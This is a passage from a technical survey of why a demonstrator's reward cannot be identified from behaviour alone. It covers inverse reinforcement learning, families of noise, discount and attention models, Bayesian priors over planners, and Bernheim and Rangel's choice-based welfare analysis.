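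The same thing happens when people compare options instead of acting. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models someone who compares two answers from an AI system. The log-odds of choosing one answer equal a default tendency plus the person's attention times the difference in reward. If someone chooses answer A over answer B 80% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.386. Even if B's reward is higher by 2 and attention is 1, a default of 3.386 in favour of A explains these choices perfectly. Xing proves that if the defaults are unrestricted, any reward is compatible with any comparison data.

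### Why more environments do not help

If the demonstrator is known to be optimal, an analyst can remove most of the ambiguity about its reward by changing the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One is the harmless freedom to rescale the reward or add a constant to it. The other arises because a single environment gives the agent too few choices that reveal its reward. For example, an agent that always walks to square x in a maze may also like square y, but less. The analyst can find out by moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close.

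Amin and Singh give a procedure for an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until one is left, which is the best state. Find the worst state in a similar way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent either stay there or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is close to indifferent.

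If the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and the agent is indifferent at α = 0.7, the state is worth 0.3. The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that observing two or more noisily optimal demonstrators in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant.

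In Amin and Singh's tests, an agent that always picks what is worst for it stays in its worst state whenever it can, so the procedure labels that state the best. A state with a true value of 0.3 gets a value of 0.7. The agent's choices are consistent in every environment, so no further experiment would expose the mistake.

Theorem 1 already covers this case, because an analyst can treat any collection of environments as one large environment whose state records which of them the demonstrator is in. The planner that ignores its reward then returns whatever the demonstrator did in each. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this ambiguity to Amin and Singh's list as a third kind. It also goes beyond what economists usually mean by the identification problem, because here the analyst doesn't know how the policy depends on the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*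 (2026), a survey, writes the policy as a known function of the discount factor, the reward and the agent's beliefs, and explains that nobody can invert even this function without further restrictions.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) puts the point in terms of error rates. Suppose two possible worlds produce identical records but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only the record behaves the same way in both, so its probabilities of choosing correctly in the two worlds sum to at most one. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The paper stresses that a longer record of the same kind does not lower this bound.

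### Acting without knowing the reward

An agent meant to help the demonstrator could still look for a policy that does tolerably well under every reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work. It studies agents that observe their reward through a faulty channel, such as a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false, or whether showering is what is truly rewarded and the reading for baking cakes is false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to demonstrators by treating the observed policy as a corrupted version of an optimal one.

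The proof uses the regret, or loss, of the agent's own policy. Suppose this policy earns G under some reward R, while the best policy earns M and the worst earns m. The agent's regret is then M − G. Under the opposite reward, −R, the agent's policy earns −G and the best policy earns −m, so the agent's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. The demonstrator's behaviour is compatible with both rewards, so the analyst can exclude neither. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the theorem that, for any policy, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible.

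The largest losses from the two-option example also apply to the agent. Tossing a coin has a largest loss of 0.95, half the maximum of 1.9, and copying a demonstrator who waits 80% of the time has a largest loss of 1.52. Copying is therefore worse than tossing a coin when the two are compared by largest loss.

With more options, the agent can't get its worst-case regret down to half the maximum. Suppose there are ten options, one worth 1 and the others worth −1, and the agent doesn't know which is the good one. Choosing uniformly at random gives a regret of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Any other policy chooses some option less than a tenth of the time, and its regret is higher than 1.8 if that option is the good one.

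This can happen even when the set of candidate rewards doesn't contain every possible reward. A later theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that if the set includes typical rewards and their opposites, no policy is guaranteed to lose less than half the attainable value.

These are worst cases, and they often involve a person who reliably chooses what they like least. Since hardly anyone believes that people are like this, an analyst might reasonably give such explanations less weight instead of treating every compatible reward alike.

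### Discounting complicated planners

A planner that contains a complete list of what the demonstrator does looks contrived, and Occam's razor is the usual remedy for contrived explanations. Its most general formal version measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. One would expect this to favour a sensible planner with a sensible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, beginning with three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

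- **Indifferent:** the planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- **Greedy:** the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other.
- **Anti-greedy:** the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other.

Given any compatible pair, all three degenerate pairs take little extra code to describe. A program for one of them can begin with the shortest program that outputs some compatible pair (p, R), which may be the pair that describes the person correctly. A few extra lines apply p to R to get π, and a few more package π as the degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, they define a reward that depends on whether an action matches π, and a planner that searches for the action with the largest reward. These extra lines are the same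 however complicated the person is. If they take c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R). For example, if (p, R) describes someone who loves chocolate and is fairly good at getting it, then (−p, −R) describes someone who hates chocolate and is fairly good at getting what they hate. Reversing a pair twice restores it, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most the complexity of the reversal.

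Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is as simple as possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone leaves the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but still allows a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest. Counting running time as well as length doesn't affect the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than π. The greedy planner looks slow because it has to run π once for every action it considers. If planners have access to the program that computes the reward, though, a greedy planner can detect π in that program and run it only once.

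### How far the simplicity argument goes

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the correct planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra lines are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

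An explanation within c bits of the simplest can still be much less probable than the simplest. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. A reviewer of the paper's draft for the NIPS 2018 conference made the related complaint that c could be large and that the draft gave no upper limit on it.

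A simplicity prior could still strongly favour the right pair over its reverse, but which of the two is shorter depends on the conventions of the language used to describe them. Control engineers often describe a machine as minimising a cost, and minimising the cost −R is formally the same as the reversed pair. A language built for them might make the reversed pair shorter. The program also doesn't indicate whether a helper should raise or lower the number it contains.

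The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest explanation, but the correct pair might itself be the simplest. Perhaps the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour works by planning for what the person really wants. A degenerate pair would then need that program plus some extra code, so choosing the simplest pair would give the correct one. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the correct pair to be substantially longer than the simplest one. They conjecture that it is, and call their arguments for this mostly qualitative.

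One argument that the correct pair of planner and reward is longer than the alternatives starts from how complicated human irrationality is. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to get all such details right. But so does any program that reproduces the behaviour, so these details don't show that the correct pair is longer.

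Their second argument is that judgements of rationality contain information that behaviour doesn't. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. This is better evidence, though it also casts doubt on whether there is a single correct pair. Finally, they point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences. That is weak support, since a short program can be very hard to find.

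A stronger argument rests on the mistakes each pair implies. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs the demonstrator never makes one, and under the anti-greedy pair they lose the same amount at every step. The correct pair implies a detailed pattern of larger and smaller mistakes across all situations. Unless a short program can compute that pattern from the behaviour, the correct pair must be longer than a degenerate one. It is still unknown whether such a program exists. The same NIPS reviewer first called the assumption that none exists unjustified, then found the explanation in the author response convincing and raised the paper's score. The reviewer still recommended less emphasis on the no-free-lunch result because Everitt and colleagues had already proved it.

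Choosing between explanations that make the same predictions matters more for preferences than for physics, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour can imply that a helper should do opposite things. One could object that this reasoning would also discredit Occam's razor in physics, where a "law" that merely lists every event is compatible with all the evidence too. But *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used to make predictions.

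Another approach is to accept a reward only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. This excludes the greedy pair, whose reward is about as complicated as π. But applying the test means looking for a reward that the agent is good at maximising, which already assumes a good deal about the planner. Even then the reward may not be unique. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* sets out a research programme in AI alignment, and in the discussion of it the author concedes that a conjecture about utility functions and optimal policies is false as stated, because of the usual freedom in assigning values to actions the agent never takes.

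The reversed pair is a solid argument against relying on simplicity as long as the language doesn't favour one sign over the other, but the claim that Occam's razor would prefer a degenerate pair to the correct one is a plausible conjecture. Later researchers often cite the conclusion without making this distinction. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, reports that simplicity biases are in general insufficient to recover an agent's true preferences.

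### A prior over planners

A Bayesian analyst doesn't have to treat all planners equally or rank them by length. They can assign each planner a probability and average. The probability of the observed policy given a reward is then

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is undefined without P(p), the prior over planners. When the analyst knows the policy exactly, P(π | R, p) is 1 if the pair is compatible and 0 if it isn't. The evidence for a reward is therefore just the total prior weight of the planners that would turn it into π. Any two compatible pairs keep the relative odds they had before the analyst saw anything.

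Suppose an analyst observes the demonstrator who waits 80% of the time, considers only β = 1 and β = −1, and treats every reward in the square as equally likely beforehand. If the analyst gives β = 1 a prior probability of 99%, a long record of choices leads them to a 99% probability that waiting is better. If they give it 50%, they end up at 50%, where they started. Even a million choices would not change either answer. The conclusion still depends on an assumption about rationality, now expressed as the prior weights on the two values of β.

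Economists have studied this problem for models in which many parameter values fit the data equally well. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into two parts. The first covers what the data can reveal, here the policy, and is updated by the data. The second distributes probability among the parameter values that fit equally well, here the compatible pairs, and no amount of data changes it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) concludes that a standard Bayesian decision rule depends on this second part even with unlimited data.

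Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest that the analyst consider every possible version of the unrevisable part of the prior and report the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. If the lowest probability that waiting is better were 60%, the analyst could state that figure without defending any particular prior. In the example with β = 1 and β = −1, however, the lowest probability is 0 and the highest is 1. With all planners allowed, the same is true of any claim about the reward that holds for some rewards in the square and fails for others. To narrow that range, the analyst has to exclude some planners or add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a judgement about rewards or rationality that cannot be derived from observation alone.

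## Unions over restricted families of behavioural models

A union over every conceivable planner rules out no rewards, and a single assumed planner can be wrong without the analyst noticing. Most analysts may not know how noisy or patient a person is, or which options the person noticed, but they feel sure that the person isn't trying to do badly. A union over a family of planners that fits this partial knowledge can still rule out rewards, and how many depends on what is allowed to vary within the family.

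### Noise of unknown form

Skalse and Abate define a broad class of models that suits an analyst who knows that the demonstrator makes mistakes but not what kind. A model belongs to the class if, for every reward, it gives each action a positive probability in every state, and the most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones. The Boltzmann-rational model belongs to it at any positive β. So does a model of someone who takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random.

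Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who fits a Boltzmann model always recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator's true model is in this class. They also prove that if the true model is outside the class but gives every action a positive probability, the analyst will get the optimal policies wrong for at least one reward.

The union over the class is the set of rewards whose optimal actions are the ones the demonstrator takes most often. By the definition of the class, any reward that is feasible under one of its models has this property. Conversely, for any reward with this property, the class contains a model that returns the observed policy for that reward and acts like a Boltzmann model for all others, so the reward is feasible.

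For the demonstrator who waits 80% of the time, this means x < 0.9y, which is half the square. A demonstrator who waits 51% or 99% of the time gives the same half, because the union depends only on which action is more frequent. That half contains rewards under which waiting is better by 0.001 and rewards under which it is better by 1.8.

The Boltzmann model with an unknown positive β leaves the same half. With three actions, the two families leave different sets of rewards. Suppose a demonstrator takes a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The broad class implies only that a is best, which leaves a third of the possible rewards if each action's reward lies between −1 and 1. The Boltzmann model with unknown β also implies that b is better than c, and that b's reward lies about 39% of the way down from a's to c's, whatever β is. The analyst can then rank all policies, including those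 that mix actions.

Skalse and Abate give an informal reason why not knowing β loses so little information about the reward. The space of possible policy rankings has one dimension fewer than the space of possible policies. A model that can explain every policy therefore needs one dimension beyond the ranking, and in the Boltzmann model that dimension is the scale of the reward. If β is unknown, only this scale is lost.

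The maximum-causal-entropy model, one of the three standard models, falls outside the broad class. Its demonstrators may take a worse action more often than a better one because the worse action leads to a state with more choice. In the version of the two-option example where waiting leads to two buttons, both worth y, taking x now is clearly better if x = 0.5 and y = 0.3. But with λ = 1, the demonstrator values waiting at 0.9(0.3 + ln 2) = 0.89 and waits about 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes the broad class concludes that waiting is better, so the union excludes the true reward.

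Adding the maximum-causal-entropy model to the family protects against this error, but it can leave the feasible set almost unrestricted. Suppose the analyst sees someone wait 60% of the time in the two-button version, and knows neither β nor λ. Every positive β implies that waiting is better, while every positive λ implies that taking x now is better, because 0.9y − x = −0.22λ. The union of the two feasible sets is therefore the whole square except the line x = 0.9y. The two families imply opposite preferences whenever the demonstrator waits between 50% and 65% of the time. Above 65% they both imply that waiting is better, and below 50% that it is worse.

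Exactly optimal demonstrators also fall outside the class, because they never take inferior actions. Skalse and Abate expect this to matter less in practice, since most sensible algorithms would treat an action that never appears as merely rare. Systematic mistakes matter more, because no model in the class describes someone whose most frequent action is not their best one, such as a person who smokes most evenings but would be better off not smoking.

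### When one model can stand in for a family

In an appendix, Skalse and Abate define what it means for one model to be robust to a whole family. A model g that returns a single policy implements a set-valued model G if g(R) is in G(R) for every reward function R. The analyst's model f is robust to G if it is robust to every g that implements G.

The definition was meant for ties, where a demonstrator has a fixed habit, unknown to the analyst, for choosing between equally good policies. It applies equally well to noise. Let G(R) contain every policy that gives all actions a positive probability and makes the optimal ones the most probable. The Boltzmann model is then robust to G if the analyst only needs the inferred reward to have the right optimal policies.

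Skalse and Abate also consider letting f itself return a set of policies, but find this less satisfactory. Their theory would then assume that the analyst sees every policy in the set, while a single demonstrator shows only one.

If f is robust to a family G, every reward in the union over G's models is equivalent to the reward that f recovers, whatever policy the analyst observes. The size of the union does not show this. For example, the union x < 0.9y covers half the square, but every reward in it makes waiting the best choice, so an agent that has to make this same choice for the demonstrator needs to know nothing more. If the agent has to choose between x and a third option, the differences between those rewards matter.

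### An unknown discount factor

All the noise families above treat the discount factor γ as known. Skalse and Abate showed that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to large errors, which is a good reason to leave it free. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward feasible if the demonstrator is optimal under it for at least one γ between 0 and 1. Their explicit formula is the usual one for an optimal demonstrator with γ left free, so the feasible set is a union over discount factors.

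In the two-option example, a demonstrator who always waits must have x ≤ γy for some discount factor γ. If y is positive, a γ close to 1 is the most permissive and allows any x below y. If y is negative, a γ close to 0 is the most permissive and allows any x below zero. The union covers 62.5% of the square, compared with 50% for a single known γ.

The analyst can still conclude that x is not greater than both y and zero, but not that y is greater than x. For example, x could be −0.2 and y −0.8, like a small bill now or a larger one later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.2 values the later bill at −0.16 and so puts off paying.

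If the analyst knows that both rewards are positive but doesn't know the discount factor, waiting for y shows that y is greater than x. Taking x now doesn't show which reward is larger, because a sufficiently impatient person would take any positive x over any later y.

A narrower range of discount factors enlarges the union much less. If γ lies between a and b, the union for someone who always waits covers a fraction 1/2 + (b − a)/8 of the square, which is about 52% for a range from 0.8 to 0.95. The union grows with the delay, because small differences in γ compound. If y arrives ten steps later, the same range gives it a weight between 0.11 and 0.60, and the union covers about 56%.

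### Drawing conclusions from a union

The intersection over all discount factors between 0 and 1 contains the rewards under which waiting is optimal however patient the demonstrator is. It covers 37.5% of the square. An analyst who treats these rewards as the robust explanations, and trusts whatever they have in common, could wrongly conclude that x is never positive.

But an intersection can exclude the true reward, as it did with the two crude models. Here it excludes x = 0.5, y = 0.8, because a very impatient person with those rewards would take x. Those could still be the true rewards, since a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait.

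An analyst can require a conclusion to hold under every model. Every feasible reward at every discount factor γ satisfies the条件 that x is not greater than both y and zero, so this conclusion holds throughout the union. The stronger conclusion that x is not positive holds throughout the feasible set only in the limit as γ approaches 0. When β is positive but unknown, no reward is feasible for every β, yet every β implies that waiting is better.

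### Can data choose the discount factor?

Xu and colleagues propose learning the reward and the discount factor together. They prove a bound on how much value the demonstrator's task would lose if an agent used the learned pair. Let γ be the true discount factor, γ′ the one the analyst uses, r the largest possible reward, N the number of recorded state–action pairs, n the number of states, and M the number of policies that can be optimal at γ′. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

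2r/(1 − γ′)² · √(ln(nM/δ) / 2N) + r(γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

The first term comes from limited data and grows with γ′. The second comes from planning with the wrong horizon and falls to zero as γ′ approaches γ. Xu and colleagues conclude that, with little data, a discount factor below the true one can give a policy closer to the demonstrator's.

The bound is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90r, while no policy can lose more than 100r. The proof also uses the reward in the estimated feasible set nearest to the true reward, but an algorithm may choose a different one.

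Part of the explanation depends on M, which Xu and colleagues say grows from 1 at a discount factor of zero to nearly the total number of policies as the discount factor approaches 1. This holds only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed. If the rewards can vary freely, a reward of 1 for every action a deterministic policy takes and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at every discount factor, so M doesn't change. For the same reason, observing one deterministic policy never rules out any discount factor.

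Their experiments used two grid worlds with a few rewarding goals and two with rewards that depended on nearby objects, all with a true discount factor of 0.99. In each of ten random environments per task, they learned a reward from 80% of the data with each of 20 lower discount factors, then kept the discount factor that best predicted the demonstrator's actions in the remaining 20%. They tested a linear-programming method and a maximum-entropy method. In all four tasks the best discount factor was below 0.99, and the one this procedure chose did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy.

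The score counted the states where the learned policy differed from the demonstrator's, so it measured how well the method copied behaviour, not whether it recovered the true reward. With plentiful data, the linear-programming method already made few errors at very small discount factors, because it could match the demonstrator one step at a time. The extreme case of this one-step matching is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair.

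So the procedure is a sensible way to choose a discount factor for imitation. But it doesn't narrow the family for an analyst who wants to know what the demonstrator values, and in these experiments it selected, by design, discount factors that the demonstrator didn't have.

### Unknown attention

A person may choose the best option they noticed and still miss a better one. When there are only two options, a person either considers both and is fully attentive, or considers only one, in which case their choice reveals nothing about their preferences.

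Suppose a demonstrator with five options considers at least k of them and chooses the best of those, and the analyst knows k but not which options the demonstrator considered. The chosen option beats at least k − 1 others, so it must be among the demonstrator's top 6 − k. Any ranking that places it there is feasible, because the demonstrator may have overlooked exactly the better options.

There are 120 possible rankings of five options without ties. One observed choice leaves 24 of them if k is 5, 48 if k is 4, 72 if k is 3, 96 if k is 2, and all 120 if k is 1. At k = 3, the analyst knows that the chosen option beats at least two others but not which ones, so the analyst can't tell whether it beats any particular rival.

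Repeated choices can narrow the set of possible rankings if the demonstrator's preferences are stable and their attention varies. With k = 3, someone who picks A from the five options one day and B the next must have both in their top three, which leaves 36 rankings. If they later pick C as well, 12 remain. If they then pick D, none remain, so either k = 3 was wrong or the preferences changed. Repeated choices can therefore refute even a wide family that leaves attention free.

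The economists Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) worked out the population version in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. They assume that each person chooses the best option from a set that the analyst can't see. The set has a known minimum size, κ (kappa), but they assume nothing else about how it arises, so a person's attention may depend on their tastes. They also assume a form for the utility function and for the distribution of tastes in the population, with unknown parameters.

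Their main theorem characterises the parameter values that could have produced the observed choices. For any group of fewer than κ options, the share of people who choose from the group cannot exceed the share who rank at least one of its members among their best |D| − κ + 1 options, where |D| is the number available. For example, with five options and κ = 3, if 40% of people choose A, then parameter values that put A in the top three for only 30% of people are infeasible. Parameter values that pass every such test, at every combination of observed characteristics, are feasible under at least one pattern of attention, so the feasible set is exactly a union over patterns of attention.

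Barseghyan and colleagues note that the model has no empirical content at κ = 1, which matches the 120 surviving rankings. But they also show that the model can allow some people to consider only one option, as long as the analyst can cap their share. If the cap is 20% and 40% of people choose A from five options, at least a quarter of the population must rank A above their worst option. People who consider only one option choose it whatever their preferences, but a population can include some of them without making the union vacuous. This doesn't work with a single demonstrator, because the analyst can't tell whether that person considers only one option.

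Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car insurance, where each household chooses a deductible, the amount it pays towards a claim before the insurer pays the rest. A lower deductible comes with a higher premium. Earlier studies had often assumed that households considered every deductible, and some inferred implausibly strong risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues instead assumed that households maximise expected utility and consider at least three deductibles. They found that low risk aversion could explain the choices, with at least a quarter of households close to indifferent to risk. For the model to explain the choices, more than three quarters of households must have considered only some of the deductibles.

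A household that pays a lot for a low deductible may be very afraid of losses, or it may never have considered higher ones. Showing it all its options would help only in the second case, because in the first it has already chosen what it wants. The finding about limited attention depends on assuming expected utility, since a different account of how people evaluate risk might explain some of the same choices with full attention.

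### Unknown information

People also make choices that look bad in hindsight because of what they believed at the time. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, ask which sequences of actions could have been taken by an agent who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. The analyst knows the utility function, perhaps except for some parameters, but not the agent's initial beliefs or the signals that arrive between actions. The agent's actions cannot affect the signals, which excludes someone who tries an option to learn about it.

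In one example, a chief executive can invest 1 unit in each of two rounds. Investing in both rounds returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing otherwise. The executive invests once and then stops, for a certain loss of 1. Not investing at all would have been better under any conditions, but the executive may still have acted rationally, because good news may have come before the first round and bad news after it.

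To find out which sequences no information could justify, de Oliveira and Lamba use deviation rules. A deviation rule replaces each sequence of actions with another one, possibly chosen at random, and may not use any action before the agent has reached it. Their main theorem is that a sequence cannot be rational under any information if and only if some deviation rule does two things:

- it makes the agent strictly better off along that sequence, whatever the state of the world;
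- it never makes the agent worse off along any other sequence.

The executive's choice passes. A rule against investing would have to apply before the second round, so it would also stop the executive from investing twice when conditions are good, which would have earned 2.

A second example recovers a preference, the discount factor δ. A firm can bet on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait a period before betting, which multiplies the payoff by δ, so waiting earns at most 5δ. Betting now on a coin toss earns 4 on average, whichever technology is right. A firm that waits must therefore have a δ of at least 0.8, whatever it knew or expected to learn. This limit is exact, because a firm that starts out thinking each technology equally likely to be right, and will learn the answer while waiting, would be willing to wait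 at any δ from 0.8 upwards.

Data on many firms can be more informative if the firms share the same utility function and receive independent signals. For instance, if 80% of firms wait and then bet on the same technology, δ must be at least 0.91. In the executive's problem, at most two thirds of a large population can rationally invest once and pull back. The signals must be independent because a single piece of public news that turned out to be false could lead every firm to pull back.

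These results start from a utility function that the analyst mostly knows. As de Oliveira and Lamba say, an analyst who assumes nothing about information has to assume something about preferences. In the two-option example, where the analyst lacks this knowledge of the utility function, suppose the demonstrator has to decide without knowing y, and the analyst sees them wait once. The demonstrator may have believed that y was close to 1, so any x below 0.9 is feasible together with any y. The union covers 95% of the square.

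Repeated observations recover much of the loss if the demonstrator's beliefs are right on average. Suppose y varies between occasions and the demonstrator always waits. Taking x every time cannot have been better on average, so x is at most 0.9 times the average y. This is the same half of the square as before, with the average y in place of y.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A learner may try an option because they don't yet know its value. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an analyst who watches a learner choose repeatedly but never sees the resulting rewards.

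In the more permissive of their two models, the learner has "no regret". Its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero as the number of choices grows. The learner may use any method that achieves this, so the family is very wide.

The analyst can then do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last choice is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total loss is at most f(T), an agent that follows this prediction loses at most 1 + f(T). For example, if the learner loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices, the agent loses at most about 0.01 per choice.

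The analyst cannot recover the full reward, for the same reason as with an optimal demonstrator. A learner who takes the same action every time may never show how bad the others are, so in the worst case the analyst's total error grows in proportion to T. Many learning methods try a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one, and an analyst who knew the method could use that pattern, but the no-regret condition doesn't guarantee the pattern.

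The no-regret condition in effect bounds the demonstrator's suboptimality, and the bound tightens over time. Suppose someone in the two-option example always waits, and their average loss is at most 0.1 after 100 occasions and 0.01 after 10,000. The feasible share of the square then falls from 55% to 50.5%, close to the 50% that is feasible when the demonstrator is optimal.

The other model is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses according to a current estimate of the rewards. The estimates must approach the true rewards fast enough that their total error also grows more slowly than T. The analyst knows β and fixes the sum of the rewards, because behaviour doesn't reveal it. They then infer the rewards as for any Boltzmann demonstrator, but replace each action's probability with how frequently the learner has taken it so far.

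Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of these estimates shrinks to zero, because early mistakes make up an ever smaller share of the record. The bound gets worse when β is small or when the learner rarely takes some action. They extend the result to problems with several states, where it covers action values in the states the learner visits often enough.

The Boltzmann learner reveals more about the rewards than the no-regret learner because it keeps making informative mistakes long after it has learned what the rewards are. To learn from these mistakes, the analyst has to assume a particular form of error, but not a particular path of learning.

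### A shared direction

| What the analyst leaves free | Observed behaviour | What remains feasible | What the analyst can still conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the noise, with the best action most frequent | Waits 80% of the time | 50% of the square | Waiting is better |
| β, if positive | Waits 80% of the time | 50% of the square | Waiting is better |
| β or λ, and which noisy model applies (two-button version) | Waits 60% of the time | All but a line | The options are not equally good |
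| Discount factor between 0 and 1, for an optimal demonstrator | Always waits | 62.5% of the square | x is not above both y and zero |
| Which options they considered, at least three of five | One choice | 72 of 120 rankings | The choice is in the top three |
| Which options they considered, at least one of five | One choice | All 120 rankings | Nothing |
| Beliefs about y | Waits once | 95% of the square | x is at most 0.9 |
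| Method of learning, with no regret | Waits on all but a vanishing share of occasions | 50% of the square, in the limit | Waiting is at least as good |

The families that remain informative about which option is better leave very different aspects of behaviour unspecified, but all their models share two properties. The demonstrator values the option they favour at least as much as at least one option they passed up, and more reward never lowers an option's value to them. The demonstrator may still discount an option heavily, be mistaken about it or be unaware of it.

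Observed behaviour can't show whether the demonstrator seeks or avoids reward, because a reversed planner with the opposite rewards fits it equally well. An analyst doesn't need to specify the size of β, the exact discount factor or the options the demonstrator considered, but has to assume this direction or learn it from another source.

Agreeing on direction isn't sufficient either, because models can still disagree about the break-even point. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models both make waiting more likely as y rises. But when the two options are equally good, the Boltzmann demonstrator in the two-button version waits half the time and the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator waits 65% of the time. A waiting rate between 50% and 65% therefore implies that waiting is the better option under the Boltzmann model and the worse one under the maximum-causal-entropy model. If the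 discount factor is unknown, the break-even value of x can be anything between zero and y, and the analyst can't interpret a choice to wait when x falls in that range.

The feasible set grows further when the analyst doesn't know several things at once. If a demonstrator waits once, 62.5% of the square remains feasible when only the discount factor is unknown, and 95% when only the demonstrator's beliefs about y are unknown. An analyst who knows neither must allow for a demonstrator who is almost perfectly patient and almost certain that y is 1. That demonstrator would wait for any x below 1, so the union fills the square.

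## The same problem in choice-based welfare economics

Economists also infer what people want from what they choose, usually to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Their standard method, revealed preference, assumes that people prefer the option they choose. The method fails when choices conflict. For example, a worker may save for a pension only if saving is the default.

One solution is to model people's mistakes and infer their true preferences from their choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008 working paper; journal article 2009) tried to do without such a model. In their view, a person's choices should guide judgements about welfare because they are that person's own, whether or not a hidden preference lies behind them. An analyst can then respect the choices that agree and leave some questions open where choices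 conflict.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalised choice situation (X, d). X is the menu of options. The ancillary condition d is anything that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as part of what the person gets, such as the wording, the default or the time of choosing.

They suggest separating features of the option from features of the condition by asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever chooses it, so colour belongs to the option. Only the person can choose on impulse, so impulsiveness belongs to the condition.

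Let C(X, d) be the options the person is willing to choose from menu X under condition d. Then

x P\* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) whose menu contains both x and y.

In words, the person never chooses y when x is also available.

Suppose someone orders lunch from a menu of fruit, yoghurt and cake, or from any two of them. In the morning they choose fruit whenever it is available, and yoghurt over cake, so P\* ranks all three pairs. At noon they do the same with fruit but choose cake over yoghurt. If the analyst treats the time of ordering as an ancillary condition, P\* still ranks fruit above the other two but no longer ranks yoghurt and cake, because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

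P\* can leave many pairs unranked, but it never contains a cycle. If a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a, the person could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because each option would be ruled out by another. Bernheim and Rangel exclude this by assuming that every finite menu occurs and that people always choose something. They also prove that any relation that ranks more pairs than P\* sometimes implies that a person should have chosen differently.

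The result can still be useful when choices conflict. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) gives an example in which the least someone will accept to give up an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on how the choice is framed. The analyst concludes that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

### How P\* compares with a feasible set

The two constructions are closest when the person follows one consistent ranking within each condition and every menu occurs under every condition. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* then contains exactly the comparisons on which all those rankings agree.

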